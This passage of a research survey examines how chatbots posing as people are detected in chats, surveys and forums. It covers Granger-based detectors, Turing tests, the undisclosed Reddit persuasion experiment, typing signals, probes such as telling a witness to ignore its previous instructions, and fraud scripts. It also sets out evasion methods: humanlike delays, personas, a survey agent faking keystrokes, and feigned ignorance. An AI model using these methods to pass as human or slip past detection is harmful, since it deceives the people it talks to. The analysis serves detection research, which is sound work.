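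They then apply the Granger causality test, a method from economics for checking whether one series helps to forecast another. Despite its name, it detects prediction and not cause. To test whether Tom's mood influences Clara's, an analyst fits two regressions. One predicts Clara's score in exchange *t* from her own previous *p* scores, where *p* is the lag:

Yₜ = α₀ + α₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + αₚYₜ₋ₚ + error

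The other adds Tom's previous *p* scores:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + βₚYₜ₋ₚ + γ₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + γₚXₜ₋ₚ + error

The larger regression always fits at least as well, because it has more information. The F statistic shows whether it fits better than chance would explain:

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / *p*] / [S₂ / (*n* − 2*p* − 1)]

S₁ and S₂ are the sums of squared errors of the smaller and larger regressions. The number of scores they predict, *n*, is the number of messages per speaker minus *p*, because the first *p* messages lack a full history.

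Suppose Tom and Clara have written twelve messages each and the lag is 1, so *n* is 11. The squared errors add up to 4.0 without Tom's scores and 2.5 with them, so F is (1.5/1) / (2.5/8) = 4.8. This is below the cutoff of 5.3 at the usual 5% level, so the influence is not significant, even though Tom's scores removed more than a third of the error. With thirteen messages each and the same errors, F would be 5.4 and the cutoff 5.1, so the influence would be significant.

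Yi and colleagues repeat the test for many pairs of features, in both directions and with lags of up to 5. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of an F at least this large if there were no influence. The list of p-values is the dialogue's Granger vector. Pairing three features per speaker in every combination, in both directions and at five lags, would make 90 tests, and four or five would come out significant by chance even if neither speaker influenced the other.

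The vector does not classify the dialogue directly. Yi and colleagues use it to train a language model that reads the dialogue's text. Training minimises the sum of three losses, which are penalties for wrong predictions:

- The **classification loss** penalises the model for misjudging whether the second speaker is a person or a machine.
- The **Granger loss** penalises it for mispredicting which of the tests have a p-value below 0.05.
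- The **semantic loss** penalises it for mispredicting which of four defects another language model found in the dialogue: unmet goals, false or inconsistent facts, breaches of common sense, and incoherent logic.

Once trained, the detector classifies a dialogue in a single pass. It apparently runs no Granger tests on new conversations, so any information it uses about influence must come from the words.

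### ChatbotID's results

Yi and colleagues made machine versions of conversations between people from published collections. DailyDialog contains everyday conversations written for learners of English. In PersonaChat, strangers chat while playing assigned characters. In MultiWOZ, one person books hotels or trains and another plays the booking system.

| Accuracy | DailyDialog | PersonaChat | MultiWOZ |
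|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT, a text detector | 60.4% | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| Best rival on each dataset | 78.8% | 82.1% | 84.5% |
| ChatbotID | 82.8% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| *Separate runs with parts of the training removed* | | | |
| Classification loss only | 63.2% | 67.9% | 69.2% |
| Classification and semantic losses | 67.6% | 72.7% | 74.7% |
| Classification and Granger losses | 71.0% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
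| All three losses | 80.2% | 83.6% | 87.0% |

ChatbotID scored far above DetectGPT, which is a weak baseline here. Its lead over the best competing method was 4.0 points on DailyDialog, 2.9 on MultiWOZ and 0.2 on PersonaChat. ChatbotID's score on MultiWOZ varied by about 4 points between runs, so only the DailyDialog gain is clearly larger than the noise.

The runs with parts removed give better support for the Granger loss. Adding it to the classification loss raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, about twice as much as the semantic loss did. Adding both losses raised it by 16 to 18 points.

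Accuracy also rose with dialogue length, from 60% to 61% for dialogues of 1 to 5 turns, to 76% to 79% for 6 to 10 turns, and 87% to 89% above 15 turns. Yi and colleagues say this is because a stable pattern of influence takes time to appear.

### Replaced turns

Yi and colleagues made each machine dialogue by having a language model rewrite all of one speaker's messages in a finished conversation between two people. They left the other speaker's messages unchanged. The model could react to that person, but the person could not have reacted to the model because their messages were written before it was involved.

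Suppose Maya writes that she failed her driving test, Ben asks whether the parking was the problem, and Maya answers, "Yes, I hit a cone." If a model replaces Ben's question with "I'm sorry, when can you retake it?", her next message is still "Yes, I hit a cone."

One-way influence is therefore built into the data. Yi and colleagues illustrate their idea with average p-values from 200 DailyDialog conversations.

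| Direction of influence | Two people | Person and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| First speaker on second | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Second speaker on first | 0.01 | 0.45 |

When one series has no influence on another, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. The chatbot's average of 0.45 is close to that, as expected, because its messages in this data cannot affect the person's. The small difference might arise because the model's replies sometimes resemble the human ones they replaced. The result is not evidence about how people respond to chatbots.

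Replacing turns also leaves some replies that don't fit the turn before them, like Maya's answer to a question nobody asked. A classifier can learn to spot these, and the semantic loss encourages this because incoherent logic is one of the four defects it covers. In a real conversation, the person answers what the machine wrote, so this clue disappears.

Yi and colleagues trained ChatbotID on DailyDialog alone and tested it on three other collections, where it scored 81% to 84%. This shows that it works on new topics, but they built all the machine dialogues in the same way.

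The other check used the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat, in which people did react to the machine. ChatbotID scored 79.1%, and Yi and colleagues conclude that the one-way signal is not a product of their method. But the best rival, OUTFOX, scored 78.4%. Yi and colleagues do not describe any human conversations in this test. If there were none, the score is only the share of ChatGPT conversations that the detector recognized, and a program that always answered "machine" would score 100%. They also did not repeat the test without the Granger loss, so ChatbotID may have recognized ChatGPT by its wording.

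### Too few turns for the test

The formula for F works only if *n* − 2*p* − 1 is at least 1, so each speaker needs more than 3*p* + 1 messages. Near that minimum, the test can detect only very strong influence.

| Lag | Fewest messages per speaker | F needed at that minimum (5% level) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 161 |
| 2 | 8 | 200 |
| 5 | 17 | 230 |

Most of the dialogues in these collections are short. DailyDialog conversations average 7.85 messages and PersonaChat conversations average 14.75, or about four and seven per speaker (Bhatt and Rios, 2021, *Detecting Bot-Generated Text by Characterizing Linguistic Accommodation in Human-Bot Interactions*). The average DailyDialog conversation is too short to test whether one speaker influences the other, even with a lag of 1.

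Yi and colleagues removed short dialogues, giving 20 turns as an example cutoff. If a turn is one message, each speaker has ten messages at the cutoff, enough for lags of 1 and 2 but not for longer lags. If a turn is an exchange of two messages, a lag of 5 is possible, but a dialogue would have to be five times the average DailyDialog length to be kept. Under either reading, the cutoff would also have removed the dialogues of 1 to 5 turns for which they report results, unless they made those by truncating longer ones.

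The very low p-values for human pairs are also hard to explain. With ten messages each and a lag of 1, a p-value of 0.01 requires an F of about 13.7. To reach that, the partner's previous score would have to remove 70% of the error left after accounting for the speaker's own previous score, which would be a very strong link for small talk.

Longer dialogues also contain more text, so the rise in accuracy with length doesn't show that the speakers influence each other. *SPADE* (2025), which tries to detect chatbots posing as customers in service chats, found the same rise using ordinary text classifiers.

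### How people respond to real chatbots

A fair test of one-way influence needs conversations in which a person reads and answers the machine's own messages. Bhatt and Rios (2021) used such conversations, from contests in which volunteers and paid workers chatted with bots. They measured accommodation as the share of replies that use a type of word when the previous message used it, minus the share of all replies that use it. For example, if 30% of replies to messages with a negation ("not", "never") also contain one, and 22% of all replies do, the score is 0.08.

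They trained classifiers to tell from these scores whether a conversation included a bot, and graded them by macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for both kinds of conversation. Classifiers that used only the known human's scores, and none of the bot's words, reached a macro F1 of about 0.99 when the training and test data came from the same contest, but averaged 0.58 on data from a different source. Adding the kinds of words the human used raised that average to 0.66. The suspected bot's own accommodation scores gave only 0.46, no better than guessing. How people responded to a bot was therefore a better clue on new data than how the bot wrote, but neither worked well.

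Bhatt and Rios attribute the signal mostly to bots that converse poorly. People stopped echoing a bot that asked about their hair color twice and then replied with nonsense. Some also spent the conversation testing the bot, for example by asking whether it was a robot.

Modern models make fewer such mistakes. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) applied nearly the same measure to WildChat and to two collections of human conversations, DailyDialog and technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. The function words in the table are small grammatical words such as "the", "we" and "not".

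| Who is adapting to whom | Function words | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its user | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| User to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| Person to person, DailyDialog | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| Person asking for help to helper, Ubuntu | 0.022 | 0.104 |
| Helper to person asking for help, Ubuntu | 0.020 | 0.103 |

People adapted to ChatGPT about as much as they adapt to each other. ChatGPT adapted to them about twice as much in function words and three times as much in nouns. Blevins found the same imbalance in all eight languages tested. Influence is therefore unequal because the machine follows its partner more closely than a person would, which is not the reason ChatbotID assumes.

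These results concern word choice, while ChatbotID's main example concerns sentiment, so people could still be less sensitive to a machine's mood. WildChat's users knew they were talking to a machine. Bhatt and Rios also note that the measure assumes messages of similar length. A long answer to a question about a "function" will almost certainly contain that word, while a ten-word reply may not, so some of ChatGPT's high noun score probably reflects its long answers.

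Other work finds unequal influence. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, studied 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o. The model adapted strongly at its first turn and then levelled off, while users' pronoun use gradually moved closer to the model's. Blevins found no consistent trend over a conversation, but measured whether each reply echoes the previous message, which can stay constant while the speakers' styles slowly converge. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* found that in 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, the two sides usually converged in meaning (about 77%) but often diverged in style (about 57%).

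### Following too closely as a signal

Excessive adaptation could itself be a sign of a machine. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) tested 16 models by having them replace one speaker's lines in everyday dialogues, radio interviews and film scripts, with the original human lines as the comparison. The same method undermines ChatbotID, but it is less of a problem here because the study measured only how the model adapted to the person, whose lines it had read.

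In 62.5% of the 48 combinations of model and collection, the model matched the length of the previous message more closely than people did, and in 79.2% it reused more of that message's words. However, models trained to follow instructions, the kind an operator would most likely use, generally adapted less than raw models that had only learned to continue text. The exception was names, which the instruction-trained models repeated more often than people did. The performance of a detector that looks for excessive adaptation would thus depend on which model the operator chose, and the operator could also tell the model not to echo its partner.

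Length matching is easy to calculate from a log without reading the words. For messages of lengths *a* and *b*, the score is 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*), where 1 means equal lengths. Clara's three replies to Tom score 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, because her messages grow while his shrink. This pattern fits a fixed script better than a model that copies its partner's style, and so do the near-identical lengths at the same point in other chats. But people don't reliably match lengths either. In DailyDialog, a person's reply matched the length of the previous message significantly better than a random message did, but in the interviews and film scripts it did not.

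### A detector that reads both speakers

Zhou and Rui built a more accurate detector than ChatbotID without testing for influence between the speakers. For each exchange in a dialogue, the detector combines the two speakers' text through cross-attention, which lets a model weigh the words of one text against those of another. It then outputs a classification and carries a summary forward to the next exchange.

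The detector identified 98.1% of dialogues correctly when GPT-4o wrote the machine's part, and 96% to 97% for two models not in its training data. When Zhou and Rui removed the link between exchanges, accuracy fell to 86.8%. The detector therefore gains from context, but this may be because it detects how the speakers interact or because it has more text to judge.

Three results suggest that it relies mainly on text:

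- It was already 88% accurate on dialogues of a single exchange, when trained on dialogues of that length. One exchange gives no history of influence.
- Zhou and Rui deliberately made it pay less attention to the first speaker. They randomly dropped some of that speaker's messages during training and reduced the weight of the rest. Without this step, accuracy was 93.3%.
- They also gave it long answers by experts and ChatGPT, cut into pieces, as if the second speaker were talking to someone who said nothing after an opening question. It still classified 78% to 93% correctly, depending on the subject.

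Zhou and Rui avoided replaced turns. In one part of their data, only about 2,000 dialogues, 20 people aged 18 to 27 each talked with a language model, so they were responding to the machine. However, they knew it was an AI and chatted on assigned topics. In the rest of the machine data, over 90,000 dialogues, language models played both speakers, with human conversations as examples to imitate.

Dialogues between two models make the task easier. If the first speaker is a machine, so is the second, and the detector can use either speaker's words. Zhou and Rui give the first speaker less weight, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

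The mix also makes the 98.1% hard to interpret. The GPT-4o test included 5,500 machine dialogues, and the detector missed about 186 of them. By Zhou and Rui's figures, at most about 470 of the 5,500 involved a person, if they divided those dialogues evenly among three models. If every miss was in this group, the detector missed 40% of the conversations that most resemble Tom's. The true figure is probably lower, but they do not report it separately. The detector wrongly flagged about 9 of the 5,000 human dialogues, a false positive rate of 0.2%.

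### Text detectors on the same kinds of dialogue

The scores of ordinary text detectors show how much these results depend on the dataset.

| Detector | Dialogues | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | Yi and colleagues, one speaker replaced | 60–65% |
| DetectGPT | Zhou and Rui, whole dialogue | 54–66% |
| DetectGPT | Hager and colleagues, choosing between two dialogues | 46% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yi and colleagues, one speaker replaced | 60–63% |
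| Fast-DetectGPT | Zhou and Rui, whole dialogue | 76–98% |
| GPTZero | Hager and colleagues, choosing between two dialogues | 86–89% |

Fast-DetectGPT, a faster successor to DetectGPT, was barely better than guessing on one dataset and nearly perfect on part of another. The datasets differ in several ways, including which models wrote the text and whether they wrote one side of the conversation or both. A detector's accuracy on one dataset therefore does not reliably predict its accuracy on another.

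Hager and colleagues used transcripts of live tests in which a person questioned a human and a machine. GPTZero picked the human conversation 89% of the time when given only the respondents' messages, and adding the questioner's messages lowered this to 86%. Choosing the more human of two dialogues is easier than judging one alone, where GPTZero's accuracy was 77%. Unlike Yi and colleagues, they did not find that accuracy improved steadily with length, although they had few very long conversations.

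They also tried general-purpose language models as judges, which can assess a conversation's coherence. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 96% of the pairs when the machine had no assigned character, but only 59% when the machine was told to play an introverted student. GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same. A judge that relies on conversational behaviour may therefore be easier to mislead with a simple instruction than one that relies on word statistics.

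### Message length and dialogue acts

Message length and the order of questions and answers are easier to measure than influence. *Characterizing Man-made vs. Machine-made Chatbot Dialogs* found that machines used more words per message and more filler words than people, but the two did not differ significantly in measures related to entropy.

A dialogue act is what a message does, such as asking, answering, thanking or correcting. *Amulet* (2025) labelled the acts in conversations between people and AI assistants and found that people changed acts from one turn to the next about 73% of the time and assistants about 78%. These rates are close, so how often a speaker changes acts is weak evidence of a machine. The assistants were responding to what people asked of them, so their variety may partly reflect that of their users.

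## Experiments with live conversations

Researchers who work from logs have to infer which accounts were machines. In a dataset made by replacing some human turns with machine-written ones, the people never read what the machine wrote. A live experiment avoids both problems because the experimenter runs the machine and people reply to it. But volunteers usually know that a machine may be present, so they are far more suspicious than Tom was when Clara texted him. To study unsuspecting people, an experimenter has to deceive them.

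### Turing tests with recent models

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the test with 126 students and 158 online workers, who took turns as the judge and the human witness. The judge saw both conversations side by side and had five minutes to pick the human.

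Some models received only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen then repeated the test with 205 online workers and games fixed at 15 minutes, replacing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired the older model. The table gives the share of games in which the judge mistook the machine for the human.

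| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| Eliza | 18% | 27% | 17% |

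Across both five-minute studies, judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human, over a real person, 73% of the time. Random guessing would have given 50%, so the judges had noticed a real difference and misread it. Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that a model can fit the idea of a person better than a real person does. Some judges thought Eliza was the human because they did not expect an AI to be rude.

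*A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) objects that judges in the five-minute test had to split that time between two conversations, and notes that the models passed the 15-minute test by a narrower margin. Much of that difference could come from the change of models. Llama was the only passing model used in both versions, and its score among online workers fell from 65% to 56%, a drop that could be due to chance. In the 15-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

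A statistical detector gains evidence with every message, but these judges apparently did not. Hager and colleagues gave GPTZero paired transcripts from these five-minute games, and it got 89% of the pairs right. The judges had been right about only 55% of the same pairs, and the persona lowered their accuracy from 69% to 40%. The transcripts therefore contained evidence that people could not use, although GPTZero's makers may have trained it on text from these same models, which were already old by then.

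### How the experimenters set the machine's delays

Jones and Bergen delayed every machine message in proportion to the number of characters in the judge's last message and in the reply, as though the machine had to read and type. The judge always wrote first, messages could not exceed 300 characters, and each participant could send only one message at a time. These rules removed much of the evidence from turn structure, because a judge could not see whether a witness would start a conversation or, apparently, whether it would send three short messages in a row.

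The delay rule can itself reveal a machine to anyone with a log. If it has no random part, it has the form

delay = *a* × characters received + *b* × characters sent

where *a* and *b* never change. Two replies are usually enough to work out *a* and *b*, and every later reply then has to fit. Suppose *a* is 0.05 seconds and *b* is 0.15. A 40-character reply to a 100-character message takes 11 seconds, and so does every other reply with those lengths. A person who types the same 40 characters twice will take different times, because people hesitate, correct themselves and look away. Variations in the model's own speed would blur the pattern but probably not hide it for long.

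Judges are unlikely to notice any of this unless they time the conversation. Because every machine followed the same rule, the experiment also can't show whether the delays helped the models pass.

### What judges ask and what they notice

In 61% of the five-minute games, judges made small talk about the witness's day or job. In half, they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences, and in 19% they asked whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning.

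The judges most often cited the witness's writing style to explain their verdicts (27%), followed by how the conversation went (23%), such as whether the witness avoided questions. The most accurate verdicts relied on how a witness handled questions, such as always asking one back, or on gaps in a witness's knowledge, which suggested a person. How much the judges knew about language models and how often they used chatbots made no consistent difference.

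*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finland, which a language model also passed, and sorts the judges' reasoning into types. The researchers started with four types: the language of an answer, the self it expressed, its fit with the situation, and technical signs. They added a fifth, based on the sequence of turns, after disagreeing about how to code 20 of the exchanges. So judges do sometimes use turn structure, but their explanations may not make this obvious.

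Speech is harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best English-speaking system to be human 38% of the time, compared with 87% for real speakers. Dialogue length made no clear difference either.

### Group discussions

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could recognize a whole discussion written by machines. They took posts and comments from Reddit and had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B rewrite every comment. They then showed 203 people the real and the artificial discussion side by side and asked which was human.

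People chose correctly 61% of the time, with 66% against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama. The models had no personas and no examples to copy, so an operator who made an effort could probably fool more people.

The two versions of each discussion differed only in wording. They had the same usernames, the same reply structure and comments of about the same length. The experiment therefore measures how well people judge text and excludes nearly all interaction dynamics. A reader on Reddit could also check when the comments arrived and what else the accounts had posted.

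Longer discussions were not reliably easier to judge. Accuracy differed significantly from the single-comment result only when discussions had eight comments. With five lengths to compare, at least one difference would look significant by chance 23% of the time.

The researchers asked participants which cues had helped, and analysed the answers of the 58 people who got at least 80% right. Most (82.5%) mentioned style, especially tone and formality. About a fifth said that the artificial commenters agreed with each other too much, and 14% mentioned length, even though the researchers had matched it. The researchers suggest that models use more words to convey the same information, so their comments feel longer than they are.

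These 58 people may not have had any special skill. Each participant judged about six pairs, so scoring 80% meant getting at least five right. If everyone had the same 61% chance of judging each pair correctly, about 51 of the 203 participants would have scored that high by luck. The cues listed by the 58 may therefore be little better than a list from ordinary participants.

### The undisclosed experiment on r/changemyview

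On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who is persuaded awards the commenter a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post arguments written by language models, without telling the forum's users or moderators. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the comments, which the moderators later released.

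For each post, the models wrote 16 possible replies, another model ranked them, and the top-ranked one was posted after a random delay. Some replies used a profile of the poster, including age, gender, ethnicity and politics, which a model had inferred from their earlier posts. The researchers said they read every comment before it was posted to check for harm. Humans were therefore supervising these machine-run conversations, and the reviewers' working hours may have affected the posting times as much as the random delay did.

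The archive contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, or about 46 per account. An account that posts once every two or three days provides very little data on its daily rhythm. The comments are spread over 1,515 threads, so at most 17 of them can be second comments in the same thread. The accounts almost never came back to defend their arguments, which is unusual for enthusiastic debaters but common among casual users.

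Comment length may have been a better clue. Half of the comments had between 200 and 256 words. If the lengths were roughly normally distributed, their CoV was about 0.18, compared with 1 for human messages in the Yahoo! rooms, whose lengths were exponentially distributed. Arguments on a debating forum probably vary less in length than chat messages, so an analyst would have to compare the accounts with other commenters on the same forum.

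Nobody measured how many users suspected a machine. The accounts collected deltas, with reported totals of 6 to 12 each, so their arguments persuaded at least some readers. The researchers told the moderators in March, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users in late April. Reddit also did not know of the experiment until it was over, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit may still have detected some of the accounts, since a company can remove a suspicious account without learning who runs it.

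The experiment caused an outcry. Some accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the question was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The moderators answered that the researchers had manipulated people without asking first, rather than just observing them. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots.

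The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but defended the project, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit's chief lawyer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

The researchers are right that people who know they are in an experiment on AI persuasion will look for the AI. But this does not explain the invented traumas or the profiling, since neither was necessary for finding out whether a machine's arguments persuade people. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) also deceived Reddit users without their consent, in a milder way. Its accounts all gave users awards through the same automated procedure, but some profiles presented the giver as a person and others as a bot. Its researchers planned to announce the experiment publicly afterwards and list the accounts. Because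 only the label varied, the design can separate reactions to the idea of a bot from reactions to a bot's behaviour.

### What a delay does to the partner

The evidence suggests that an operator can delay replies to look human without losing much of the partner's interest. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing or advice tasks and an assistant running on GPT-4o. The assistant waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before starting each answer, with the delay fixed for each person, and then produced text at the same speed for everyone.

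People who waited 2 seconds for the assistant's answers rated them less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds did. Many took the wait as a sign that the AI was deliberating, though some people with long waits became frustrated or doubted its reliability. The delay did not change how people used the assistant.

Other studies found that slow replies do some harm. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), people who talked to animated characters found the slower ones less competent and less engaging. *Worth the Wait?* estimates that a one-unit increase on its scale of slowness lowers a ChatGPT user's chance of sending another message by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 39.2%. People expect speech to flow, which may explain why delay did more harm with animated characters than in text chat.

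The people who did write again after a slow reply also took longer to do so. A bot's delays can therefore change its partner's delays. An analyst who learns typical human latency from quick conversations may misjudge people in slow ones.

None of these results shows whether delay makes people mistake a machine for a person, because the participants knew they were using an AI. *Beyond Words* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which chatbots that paused before replying seemed more human than ones that answered almost at once, but those participants also knew they were talking to a machine. To settle the question, an experiment would have to vary the delay at random and leave people unsure whether a person or a machine was replying.

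*Dyadic* (Markowitz, 2026) presents a web platform that makes such experiments easy to run. Researchers can put a language model into a chat with people and set its reply delay, either fixed or random within a range. They can also show one participant replies suggested by a model, which the participant can edit before sending. This produces hybrid conversations with reliable ground truth, which logs from real platforms rarely provide.

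One of Markowitz's example settings, a random delay between 2 and 4 seconds, has a CoV of 0.19. A machine with this setting would be easy to detect from its timestamps, like the Yahoo! bots that picked a delay within a fixed range.

### Signals from the device

Dyadic also records how participants type and where they click while they write a message. Survey companies and websites can collect similar data, because the page that displays a text box can log what happens in it.

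When a person types an answer, the page receives key presses at uneven intervals, with some deletions. When someone pastes an answer, all the text arrives at once. A simple program that fills in a form may produce no key presses, and may click the exact centre of each button without moving the pointer there first. An AI agent that operates a browser often uses the same kind of automation software, so in its basic form it leaves the same traces.

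These traces are also easy to imitate. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that takes online surveys while keeping a consistent persona. It pauses as if reading, moves the pointer as a person might, and types its answers one key at a time, including mistakes and corrections. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions meant to catch respondents who aren't reading.

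At that pass rate, a survey with five attention checks would catch about 1% of such agents. Real respondents usually fail more often because they get bored, so removing everyone who fails a check could raise the share of machines in the data. The 99.8% figure applies to the agent's answers, not to how often a detector that examined its typing and pointer movements would catch it.

Detectors based on typing and pointer movement produce their own false positives. Some people dictate a long answer, or write it in another program and paste it. A phone has no pointer, and its keyboard can insert whole words. People who use a screen reader may not move a pointer either. A survey company that treated all of these as signs of a machine would lose many real respondents, including disabled people.

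Typing data shows only how someone entered the text, so a person who retypes a chatbot's answer looks like its author. This matters for surveys because respondents use chatbots. In a 2024 study of ways to expose language models, described below, many human participants turned out to be using language models to do the tasks.

A chat partner sees none of this data, and at most Tom sees a notice that Clara is typing, which software can switch on. He can still make a rough check from the length and delay of her messages. Her last one has 212 characters and arrived after 41 seconds, so she would have had to type 62 words a minute even if she spent no time reading or thinking. Her first reply would have needed only 27 words a minute. A fast typist could manage both, so this check suggests prepared text but doesn't prove it.

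### Active probes

Tom could also test Clara by sending her a message that a person and a machine would handle differently. Gressel, Pankajakshan and Mirsky (2024), in *Are You Human?*, tested 210 such messages on nine leading models of the time. They told the models to play a car salesman or a scammer posing as a tax official. In some tests they also warned the models about the messages and explained how to handle them.

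The researchers distinguished two kinds of challenge. An explicit challenge is a small task that is easy for people but was hard for models, such as counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". An implicit challenge is meant to make the model drop its role, for example with an instruction that overrides its earlier ones. Explicit challenges exposed the models 78.4% of the time and implicit ones 22.9%.

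People completed the explicit challenges only 78% of the time, so treating a failure as proof of a machine would wrongly flag 22% of them. A typical model in the study failed 78.4% of the time, which makes a failure 0.784/0.22 = 3.6 times as likely from such a model as from a person. If Tom thought Clara equally likely to be a person or a machine, one failure would raise the probability that she was a machine to 78%. If only one account in a thousand were a machine, one failure would raise that probability to less than 0.4%.

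Asking more questions helps, but the number needed rises quickly as models improve. For the error rates used earlier (1% false positives and 10% misses), a sequential test would need five or six challenges to expose a typical model in the study. The best model completed 56% of the challenges, and exposing it would take about 32. Few people would answer that many challenges from a stranger. The calculation also assumes independent answers, but someone who miscounts the letters in one word will probably miscount them in another.

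Newer models that reason before they answer have largely overcome weaknesses like letter counting. Tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people may now be more promising tests. Jones and Bergen's most accurate judges included those who decided that a witness was human because it didn't know something any AI should know. But a model can pretend not to know things, as Westwood's survey agent evidently did when it avoided detection on questions that a machine can answer and most people cannot.

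Implicit challenges may have stayed effective for longer. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Few judges tried either, and Jones and Bergen caution that those who did may simply have been better judges. A witness staying in character is weak evidence that it is human, since more than three-quarters of the implicit challenges in the 2024 study failed to expose a model.

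Other probes test when a machine replies, so they need no puzzle. One is to send two messages in quick succession. A person typing a reply to "Are you free on Saturday?" will usually stop when "Sorry, I meant Sunday" arrives and answer both at once. A basic program that calls a language model for each incoming message may send two separate answers, the first about Saturday. Interrupting a long exchange with a correction or a change of subject works the same way. Jones and Bergen's judges probably could not use this probe, because the interface allowed only one message at a time.

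A tester can check whether the reply delay depends on message length by sending a long string of random letters. A person sees at a glance that it is nonsense and can reply "what?" within seconds. Under the example rule above, a machine waits almost 16 seconds before sending the same reply to 300 random letters, but less than one second if it receives three. The tester has to repeat the comparison, because a single slow answer may come from a person who had put the phone down.

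Operators can counter both probes with ordinary programming, such as a short wait for further messages before replying. An AI agent that decides when to reply may not show either pattern. A strange message also warns the operator that the partner is suspicious. In a hybrid account, a person can then take over and answer the next challenge, and the partner will correctly conclude that a human is typing.

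## Fraud transcripts: conversations that follow an escalation script

The machines in the live experiments only had to keep a conversation going, but a fraudster also has to steer it towards a payment. Victims' accounts suggest that most fraudsters follow similar steps to do this.

Whitty (2015) traced this route in *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam*, using 200 posts from a victims' support site, interviews with 20 victims and an interview with a British police specialist. The scammer posts an attractive fake profile and then grooms the victim, usually declaring love and moving the chat off the dating site within a week or two. Some scammers then ask for a small gift, such as perfume, probably to test the victim. Requests for money follow. In a few cases the scammer also humiliates the victim over a webcam. In the last stage, the victim discovers the fraud.

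Requests for money varied most. Scammers usually asked for small sums and then invented an emergency that needed a large one. Some started with the emergency and asked for less if the victim refused, in one case dropping from $2,000 to $300. Others asked only for small amounts, often for a couple of years.

Scammers use the name pig butchering for investment fraud in which they "fatten" victims with attention before taking their money. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) draws on 146 victims' social media posts, 2,570 abuse reports and news coverage of 834 people. Its typical case ends when the investment platform disappears after the victim has transferred large sums. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, researchers interviewed 145 insiders from such operations, most of them trafficked workers. The insiders said that victims first see small profits, which they can often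 withdraw, before the pressure to invest more begins.

| Stage | Romance fraud | Investment fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Fake dating profile | "Wrong number" text or message on social media |
| Rapport | Love poems, constant messages | Daily check-ins, hints of wealth |
| Move to another app | Email or instant messaging | Encrypted app, often WhatsApp |
| First small payment | Gift or minor expense | Trial investment that seems to pay off |
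| Larger payments | Accident, illness or customs fee | Urgent chances to invest more |
| Extraction | New crises until the money runs out | Fees and "errors" that block withdrawals |

Victims describe these scams after they know how they ended, which may make the sequence of events look more orderly than it was. Transcripts are better evidence but rare. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) reports transcripts collected with Chatterbox, a system in which a language model played 37 invented victims on social networks and WhatsApp. Over seven weeks in 2025, it talked with 568 scammer accounts, all of which had written first. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over 7.8 days, and the longest lasted 46 days.

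In 63% of these conversations, the scammer asked to move to another app. The first mention of another app came after a median of 11 messages, and the first phone number after 24. Cryptocurrency addresses and CashApp payment accounts appeared after medians of 70 messages or more, but each was in fewer than 4% of conversations, so evidence about the final stages still comes mostly from victims.

### Language models in romance fraud

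Most of the work in these operations is typing messages. In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff contacted victims and built rapport with them, working from playbooks. One survivor described copying and pasting scripted dialogue. Once a victim trusted them, these staff passed the chat to a senior colleague who handled the money.

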